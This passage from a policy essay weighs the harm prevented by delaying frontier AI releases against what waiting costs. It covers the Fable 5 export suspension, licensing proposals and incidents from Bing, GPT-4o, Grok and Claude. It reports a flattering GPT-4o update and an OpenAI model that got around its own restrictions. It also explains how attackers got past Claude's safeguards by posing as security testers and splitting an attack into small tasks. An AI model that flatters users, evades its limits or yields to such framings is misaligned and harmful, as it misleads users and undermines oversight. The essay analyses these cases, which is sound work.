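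Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If the company knew its rule was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release, when a change would have looked less like an exception for one model. But it did publish its interpretation, which makes it harder to argue that it misled anyone. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. Under the law, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues had already noted that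 the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

Even a proven breach would not show that OpenAI released the model too early, because the missing safeguards might have prevented too little harm to justify the wait. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own safety plan and may change it, but it must not violate the plan or lie about it.

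### Laws about release and laws about disclosure

| Law | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Power over the release date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework | Signatories agree not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
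| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release | Indirect, through the report and the company's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Disclose safety practices and report serious incidents | Indirect |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclose safety practices and tests, and report serious incidents | Indirect |

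The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets an authority take a model off the market because of its risks. Companies must comply with the Act even if they don't sign the code, which is optional. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have gone further than California's SB 53 by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later rewrote it to follow SB 53 more closely.

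A disclosure law can still affect a release date. If a company finishes its tests on Monday and needs until Friday to write the report, SB 53 gives it a reason to delay the release until Friday. Google published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, which would probably now be illegal for a model that the law covers. But the law doesn't give anyone the power to block a release after reading the report.

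### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release anyway, using export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who would use it to defend software against attack. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

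A report from researchers at Amazon prompted the directive. They had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases if applied to every company.

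The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

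It is legally unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat providing answers as releasing the technology, since the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

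The government could reply that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train a copy, as Anthropic has often warned. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version. The rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as this kind of export. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a provision about military-intelligence users from specific countries. Lawfare was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "facially plausible", though it wrote before the letter became public. A customer sued on 23 June, but access returned a week later.

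On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable users regained access on 1 July after nearly three weeks. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

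The order is weak evidence that Anthropic had released Fable too early. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, waiting to fix the fault would have prevented almost no harm, because attackers could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. But the government never published a technical case against it, and Anthropic reports that the government's testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

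The process gave outsiders little basis for judging the order. The Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. A clear public standard would have made it easier to check whether that was true.

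The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first only to partners the administration had approved, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI did so but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. If GPT-5.6 came out too late, the administration is therefore at least partly responsible.

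### Proposals for a binding gate

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed replacing such improvised orders with a permanent system modelled on aviation. In the United States, an aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration's approval before it can sell a new type of aircraft. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

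Amodei previously favoured disclosure laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He thinks Mythos Preview's hacking ability has since settled the matter. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so his plan would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and protect against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

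An outside authority could require a company to take account of harm to other people, which the voluntary system leaves to the company's goodwill. Evaluators would also have a legal right of access instead of needing the company's permission.

The main objection is that the regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a regulator that hires them or depends on their advice may adopt their view of acceptable risk. Private testers have a more direct conflict of interest if developers can choose among them, because a strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. Having the government assign the testers would reduce this problem, but it would also give officials more opportunity to favour or punish particular companies, which is what the June order made people worry about.

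Another objection is that the rules would protect the biggest companies from competition. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the required tests cost $10 million per model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on testing one model, while a challenger with $100 million would spend 10%. The leading companies' support for regulation adds to this suspicion. Anthropic has promised substantial funding to promote its own proposal, and Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has also asked for regulation.

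The compute threshold would address part of this objection by exempting developers of small models. Public funding for the tests could help challengers just above the threshold. But a slow regulator would still be expensive for a company with only one product, because it would have no other income while it waited. A deadline for the regulator's decision might therefore help new companies more than a subsidy would.

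Any gate also needs a definition of failure. If one successful bypass counted as failure, no current model would pass, if Anthropic is right that no company can make a perfectly resistant model today. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. Regulators would have good reason to set the passing score themselves, because the companies drafting the scale have their own models to release.

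Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This would regulate internal use, so a company could still release the model to customers on the first day. It might even encourage earlier releases, because a company would gain less from holding back a model it couldn't yet use for research. Anthropic announced its own 14-day wait in November.

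## What harm after release shows about haste

When a model hurts people after release, the incident is useful evidence about timing if we can work out when the company could have found the fault. Critics usually take the harm itself as proof that the company hurried, but outcome bias makes that inference too quick.

### When the company could have found the fault

Faults fall into three groups:

- Known faults, which the company had seen before launch and left unrepaired.
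- Findable faults, which the company hadn't seen but would probably have found with a few more weeks of testing.
- Wide-use faults, which appear only when a great many people use the model, or use it for a long time.

Known and findable faults are evidence that a model was released too early, but wide-use faults are not, because d is close to zero for them and a delay only postpones the harm. Wide-use faults are a reason to widen access more slowly, so that ten thousand people encounter the problem before a hundred million do.

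Almost any fault looks detectable in hindsight, so a fairer question is whether a test for that kind of fault existed at the time or a similar fault had already appeared in an earlier product. Repair time also matters. If a company can fix a known fault in three days, it could have prevented the harm by releasing three days later, and preventing even modest harm would have justified so short a delay.

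| Case | Launch or change | Main repair | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot | 7 February 2023 | Limit on conversation length, 17 February 2023 | Findable, and probably known |
| GPT-4o, first release | 13 May 2024 | Withdrawal from the consumer app, 13 February 2026 | Disputed in court |
| GPT-4o, flattering update | 24–25 April 2025 | Return to the earlier version, from 28 April 2025 | Findable |
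| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | Removal of the new instructions, 8 July 2025 | Findable |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026 | Known |
| Spying campaign using Claude | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Account bans over the next ten days | Partly findable, partly wide-use |

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

Within days of Microsoft opening its new Bing to a limited set of users, the chatbot gave hostile and bizarre replies. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* reports that the chatbot told a New York Times journalist he was not happily married and wrote of wanting to steal nuclear codes.

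Very similar replies had appeared eleven weeks before the launch. According to Fortune (2023), a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) found all the same misbehaviour in that thread, including arguing and a fixation on an imaginary battle. Microsoft had reportedly run trials in India and Indonesia between November and January (Digital Trends, *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*).

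Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports Microsoft's defence that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that ran on earlier models. So the user in India may have used a different model from the one Microsoft launched. It's unclear whether anyone who chose the launch date had read the forum. But the complaint described a specific fault in a closely related product, and testers could have found it in the new one by holding long, argumentative conversations.

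Microsoft's error in releasing its Bing chatbot early was small. The chatbot's replies alarmed people and embarrassed the company, but no serious injury came to light, and Microsoft had not yet opened the product to everyone. Ten days after launch, it limited conversations to five exchanges because the worst replies came late in long ones. Its mistake was to omit this simple safeguard, which it could have added on the first day without months of extra testing.

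### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

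OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch the update. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.) The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of other users, and the users who had it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

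OpenAI relied on the quantitative results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The model's sycophancy probably came partly from a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often approve of agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the change weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI could have found this fault before launch. Its published rules discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers at Anthropic had published ways of measuring it in 2023. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the tests a model had to pass before launch did not include one for sycophancy. Adding one would probably have taken days or weeks.

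More of the same testing would have achieved very little, though. A longer A/B test would have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery, and a slower rollout could have failed for the same reason. A slow rollout protects people only if the company measures the right thing while few people have the model. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That seems right, and it means OpenAI already had a hint of the fault and needed a few days to follow it up.

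OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday it could tell the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much damage the update did in those days. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression, and to add a trial stage for volunteers.

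### GPT-4o's first release and the courts

A much more serious accusation concerns GPT-4o's original launch on 13 May 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of another plaintiff, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

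These are allegations, and there is less evidence behind them than their number suggests. Many of the complaints share lawyers and near-identical passages, and several quote the same OpenAI employee, who said the company planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Tech Policy Press traces that remark to a 2024 Washington Post report, so the complaints that repeat it all rely on one article for it. OpenAI told the newspaper at the time that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

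If OpenAI's system card is accurate, the "single week" also can't describe all the testing, because outside testers started work on early versions in March 2024. It more plausibly describes the final tests for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI would have learned little from those tests about how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. Gizmodo reports that the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said he expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned over it. If he produces dated emails showing this, they will be far better evidence than anything public so far.

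The litigation had grown a great deal by late 2026 without settling the question:

- On 3 February a judge combined twelve cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until another judge took charge, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).
- On 13 April a federal judge let a separate GPT-4o lawsuit continue alongside a related state case. The ruling concerned procedure, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* makes clear.
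- On 4 August the judge in charge of the coordinated cases approved a team of lawyers to lead them for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).
- On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety.
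- On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* courtroom report puts it.

None of these steps established whether OpenAI rushed the tests or whether longer ones would have saved anyone, and a verdict might not either. The families could win by proving that the design was dangerous or the warnings inadequate, however long the testing lasted. OpenAI could win even if its tests were poor, because a court could find that the law shields it or that the chatbot did not cause the deaths. The documents OpenAI has to hand over are likely to reveal more about the release date than the judgment does.

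The argument that OpenAI could have found the fault before release currently rests on two main points. First, Bing had shown fifteen months earlier how a chatbot could go wrong in long conversations. Second, the Raines' lawyers infer from the later GPT-5 system card that OpenAI tested almost entirely with isolated prompts. If it tested GPT-4o the same way, extra weeks of those tests would have found little, but a few days of long conversations might have found a lot.

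The parents of a young man who died after asking ChatGPT about drugs allege that it stopped refusing such questions once GPT-4o replaced the earlier model. PPC Land describes a screenshot in their complaint, dated 9 April 2024, in which ChatGPT refuses to answer questions about recreational drugs. OpenAI could have caught such a change in a day by asking the new model questions that the old one had refused. But one screenshot is weak evidence of a change, since a model may refuse one wording of a question and answer another.

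The deaths also came long after the launch. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly helped her stop her medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the claims are unproven and that OpenAI withdrew the model from its consumer app the day after she died. By then the public had been using GPT-4o for 21 months. If her parents' account is accurate, OpenAI's failure to repair or withdraw the model during those months matters more than whether it should have waited a few more weeks to release it in 2024.

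### Grok's posts and Grok's images

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update from the night of 7 July, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. They made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones. xAI said that the instructions were active for 16 hours before it removed them.

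xAI could have found this fault before the update by running the new instructions on a few thousand real posts and reading the replies. It also had a recent reason to check. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised tighter review. Waiting a day would probably have been enough in July. The incident shows haste in changing a live product, but it is poor evidence about the timing of Grok 4, a new model that xAI launched the next day.

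The sexualised images are the clearest known fault of the six cases. In late December 2025 X added a feature that let users edit a posted picture with Grok, and many used it to make real women, and some children, appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated those figures from a sample and did not establish how many images were made with the consent of the people in them. Even if only a small fraction lacked consent, the number of victims would be large.

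xAI had ample warning. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's video generator, which had a "spicy" setting, had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Programs that undress people in photographs had also been a well-known form of abuse for years. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reporters still got some such images out of Grok weeks later.

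xAI put its first broad block in place about three weeks after the feature appeared, so a delay of a month or so could have prevented much of the harm. Benefit lost during that month would have been slight, because people had plenty of other ways to edit pictures. That makes it an early-release error on almost any estimate of the harm. However, it is doubtful whether xAI would have used the month to build safeguards, since it had been advertising sexual content as a selling point. A later date helps only if the company intends to fix the fault.

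### A spying campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points in each attack. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and notified victims.

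The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Testers knew both tricks well before 2025, so they could have found the weakness. But a few more weeks of testing would not have removed it, because genuine security staff make the same requests every day, and a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders.

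A short delay would probably have postponed the campaign or led the attackers to use another company's model. They relied largely on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and Claude made the work faster. Claude also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work. A state with skilled hackers could presumably have run a slower campaign without Claude.

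A longer delay might have helped if Anthropic had used it to build better monitoring of whole accounts, since an attack is easier to spot across many requests than in any single one. But developers improve this kind of monitoring mostly by observing real attackers. Anthropic had already reported one in August 2025, a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. That case was a reason to restrict unattended hacking work to verified customers, which would not have changed the release date for everyone else.

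### How many releases go wrong

Six cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many releases they came from. By a rough count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released at least 17 leading models in 2025, from Grok 3 in February to GPT-5.2 in December. Most of them have had no publicly known serious incident that began with the launch. Apart from the spying campaign, every harm from 2025 described here involved an older model or a change to a product already in use.

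Companies often update models after release and may test these updates less than new models. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it withdrew one within days. Anyone who examines only the launch dates of new models will miss this kind of haste.

Incident databases can't supply the missing rate. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects alleged harms and near misses, mostly from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Those include fake videos, fraud and car crashes, many of them unconnected to a frontier model. The total also rises when more people use AI or journalists report on it more, even if each release is as safe as before. Other counts use different definitions. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging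 Face attack, the state's attorney general called it one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. That attack involved experimental models, so it doesn't count as a failed release.

How much a quiet record proves depends on how many serious faults ever become public. Suppose that 17 releases pass without a known serious fault, and compare careful companies, which release at an 8.5% chance of one, with hasty companies, which release at 30%. (Both figures are invented and come from the earlier worked example.)

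| Share of serious faults that become public | Chance of 17 quiet releases from careful companies | Chance of 17 quiet releases from hasty companies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 0.2% |
| One in ten | 86% | 60% |

If every serious fault became public, 17 releases with no known serious fault would be about 95 times as likely from careful companies as from hasty ones. If only one fault in ten became public, they would be about 1.4 times as likely, which is very weak evidence of care.

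Some harms stay hidden from the public because only the company can see the evidence. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's systems flagged the account of the alleged Tumbler Ridge school shooter in June 2025, eight months before the attack in British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that managers overruled a recommendation to tell the police, and OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. The public did not know about the account until after the attack.

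Other harms are spread too thinly to notice. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If bad advice seriously hurt one in a million of them, that would be 300 people a week, spread across the world and mostly unaware of the cause. An effect on suicide would be even harder to trace. The world average is about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 45,000 people in a population of 500 million would die by suicide each year without any chatbot. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, the difference would be 450 deaths a year, which news reports would not reveal. To detect an effect of that size, researchers would need usage records linked to health data, or a comparison between places that got the model at different times.

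A lack of reported harm is the weakest evidence that a release wasn't rushed when the model is open-weight, because its developer has no logs of how downloaded copies are used. Anthropic, by contrast, could search its own logs for abuse in September 2025.

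## What waiting costs

The main loss from delaying a release is the new model's weekly benefit over the best model already available (B in the release rule), for each week of the delay. An outsider can estimate this loss by starting with the value of all AI tools together and asking how much one new model adds.

### From a survey to a weekly cost

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond the price they pay. The leading companies' US revenue from these tools that year was only about $7 billion, so lost sales are a poor measure of what the public loses when a lab delays a release.

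Newer figures are almost twice as high. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each sum to calculate an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen's web page updating the study, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026.

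| Date | US consumer surplus per year | Per week | Weekly gain if a new model adds 5% | If it adds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $97 billion | $1.9 billion | $93 million | $19 million |
| July 2025 | $116 billion | $2.2 billion | $112 million | $22 million |
| March 2026 | $172 billion | $3.3 billion | $165 million | $33 million |
| July 2026 | $183 billion | $3.5 billion | $176 million | $35 million |

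The 2024 estimate is the least reliable. Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month to get it. That is also the average from the July 2025 survey, so he may have applied 2025 values to 2024 users. In a small survey in December 2024, half the users would have given up the tools for about 50 cents a month.

On the July 2026 figures, AI tools are worth $10.6 billion to American consumers over three weeks. A three-week hold on a model that would add 5% to that value costs them about $530 million, assuming the model's successor still arrives on its original date. If every later model also slips by three weeks, users lose three weeks of each improvement.

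### Whether 5% is realistic

The 5% is only an assumption, and the right release date can depend on it. In the earlier example, a week of testing prevents at most $70 million of harm, and the company should wait 12 weeks if each week of delay costs $20 million. It should wait about seven weeks if each costs $35 million, and release the model immediately if each costs $176 million.

For ordinary users, 5% looks high. The average value per user rose 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, or about 3% a month, and that includes every company's improvements and users' growing skill. Between March and July 2026, value per user fell slightly, although companies kept releasing stronger models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that most people could switch without losing much.

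A new model also reaches only its maker's customers at first. In the March survey 81% of respondents used ChatGPT and 19% used Claude. If Claude's users are typical and a new Claude model is worth 5% more to them, the gain is about $33 million a week.

A new model can offer almost no improvement for one use and a large improvement for another. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Willison (2026). Someone choosing a model by that index would have lost nothing if OpenAI had waited. But Astra matched the older Claude Fable 5 on programming tasks at less than half the cost per task, so some programmers would have paid more during the delay.

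The losses also vary widely between users. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. A 5% improvement is worth about 13 cents a week to the median user and at least $5.77 a week to those 12%. Most of the loss from a short delay would therefore fall on a minority who rely on these tools, and most people would barely notice it.

### What the survey leaves out

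The survey total covers only Americans aged 18 to 64, and it excludes companies' profits and any effect on scientific discovery. Use abroad is substantial. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that the American lead over other countries was modest and shrinking.

Medical research could matter more than all the consumer benefits. Suppose a model helps find a treatment that will save 1,000 lives a year. If a three-week hold delays the treatment by three weeks, about 58 people die who would have lived. But the hold causes that delay only if the research was waiting for the model. If the laboratory was waiting for patients to join a trial, or an older model would have found the same treatment, the hold causes no deaths. Similarly, a hold delays security work only if that work has to wait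 for the general release, and partners can start repairing software during a limited release, as Mythos's did.

The survey can also overstate the benefit, because it measures what people want, which isn't always good for them. Users in OpenAI's trial, for example, liked the update that made GPT-4o flatter them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out harms such as addiction and loss of expertise, and that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one.

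### More code, but not much more software

A new model's benefit should be easiest to see in programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from exactly a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using AI tools without the researchers knowing.

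| Measure | Increase after adopting every type of AI coding tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

People still had to review the code and decide what to publish, which limited how much of the extra work reached users. The number of new apps grew in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, where the benefits could be larger.

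One of its results concerns B, the gain from a single new model. Among early users of Claude Code, the increase in commits shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then grew sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. A release can therefore make a big difference to programmers within weeks. But if finished software rises as little relative to commits as it did overall, a model that raises commits by 30% would raise software releases by only about 5%.

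Other evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19% slower, but also other studies that found gains of 35–40%. National statistics are even harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson sees a rise in American productivity and attributes it to AI, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on data centres could explain the growth, and that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. No such figure could isolate the effect of releasing one model three weeks earlier.

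### Whether slow adoption makes delay cheap

New technologies often take decades to change how people work. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until about 1920. If companies will take years to make good use of AI, a three-week delay may seem trivial.

That conclusion is true only if businesses can keep preparing during the delay. Suppose a model will be replaced after 26 weeks, and its benefit grows steadily from zero to $100 million a week over that period. If businesses can prepare with an older model, a three-week delay costs them only the first three weeks of benefit, about $17 million. If they can't start preparing until the release, the benefit starts growing three weeks later, and they lose about $283 million by the time the replacement arrives.

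For most companies, the case where waiting does less harm seems more realistic. A business can train its staff and reorganise its work around AI using last month's model, then switch when the new one appears. The main exception is a model that can do something its predecessors couldn't do at all, because nobody can build a product around an ability that doesn't exist yet.

Adoption also isn't slow everywhere. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers took up coding agents very quickly in the first half of 2025. Consumers can benefit even faster, since a company can change the model behind its app overnight. Holding a model back briefly therefore does little harm to a factory or hospital that would be slow to adopt it, but more to a programmer who would have used it the same day.

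### The argument for learning by release

OpenAI argues that holding models back also carries safety risks. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended releasing gradually stronger systems, so that people and governments could adapt while "the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company wanted to avoid a sudden leap to a very powerful system that left only "one shot to get it right". Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

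Part of the argument against waiting is that use reveals faults that tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a model that worked on its own for long periods and sometimes got around its restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this, but staff noticed it during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

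OpenAI also expects society to adapt better if it can see the technology improve. A school can't rewrite its exams for a model its teachers have never tried. This argument is plausible, but it supports frequent small improvements more than rapid ones. Scott Alexander made this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. If OpenAI wanted society to adjust gradually, he wrote, it would release one model, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and, when he wrote, was about to announce GPT-4.

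Holding models longer makes each release a bigger jump only if the company also releases fewer of them. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and holds each one for three months. The public still gets a new model every three months, and each jump is the same size as before. If the company instead cancels every second release, the jumps become twice as large. The concern about jumps is therefore a good argument against cancelling releases or holding models indefinitely, but a poor one against a few extra weeks of testing for each model.

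Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's successive models will always be so similar (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI accepts that the approach has limits. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In 2025 it wrote that it might restrict some systems to trusted users.

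### What the argument leaves out

A company can learn a lot without releasing a model to everyone, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. How much it learns depends on who has access and how rare the fault is. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 typical users has only about a 10% chance of including a single case, while a trial with a million should include about ten. Fifty corporate partners could find many software bugs and still never encounter a lonely teenager who talks to the model every night. Keeping a model inside the company can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

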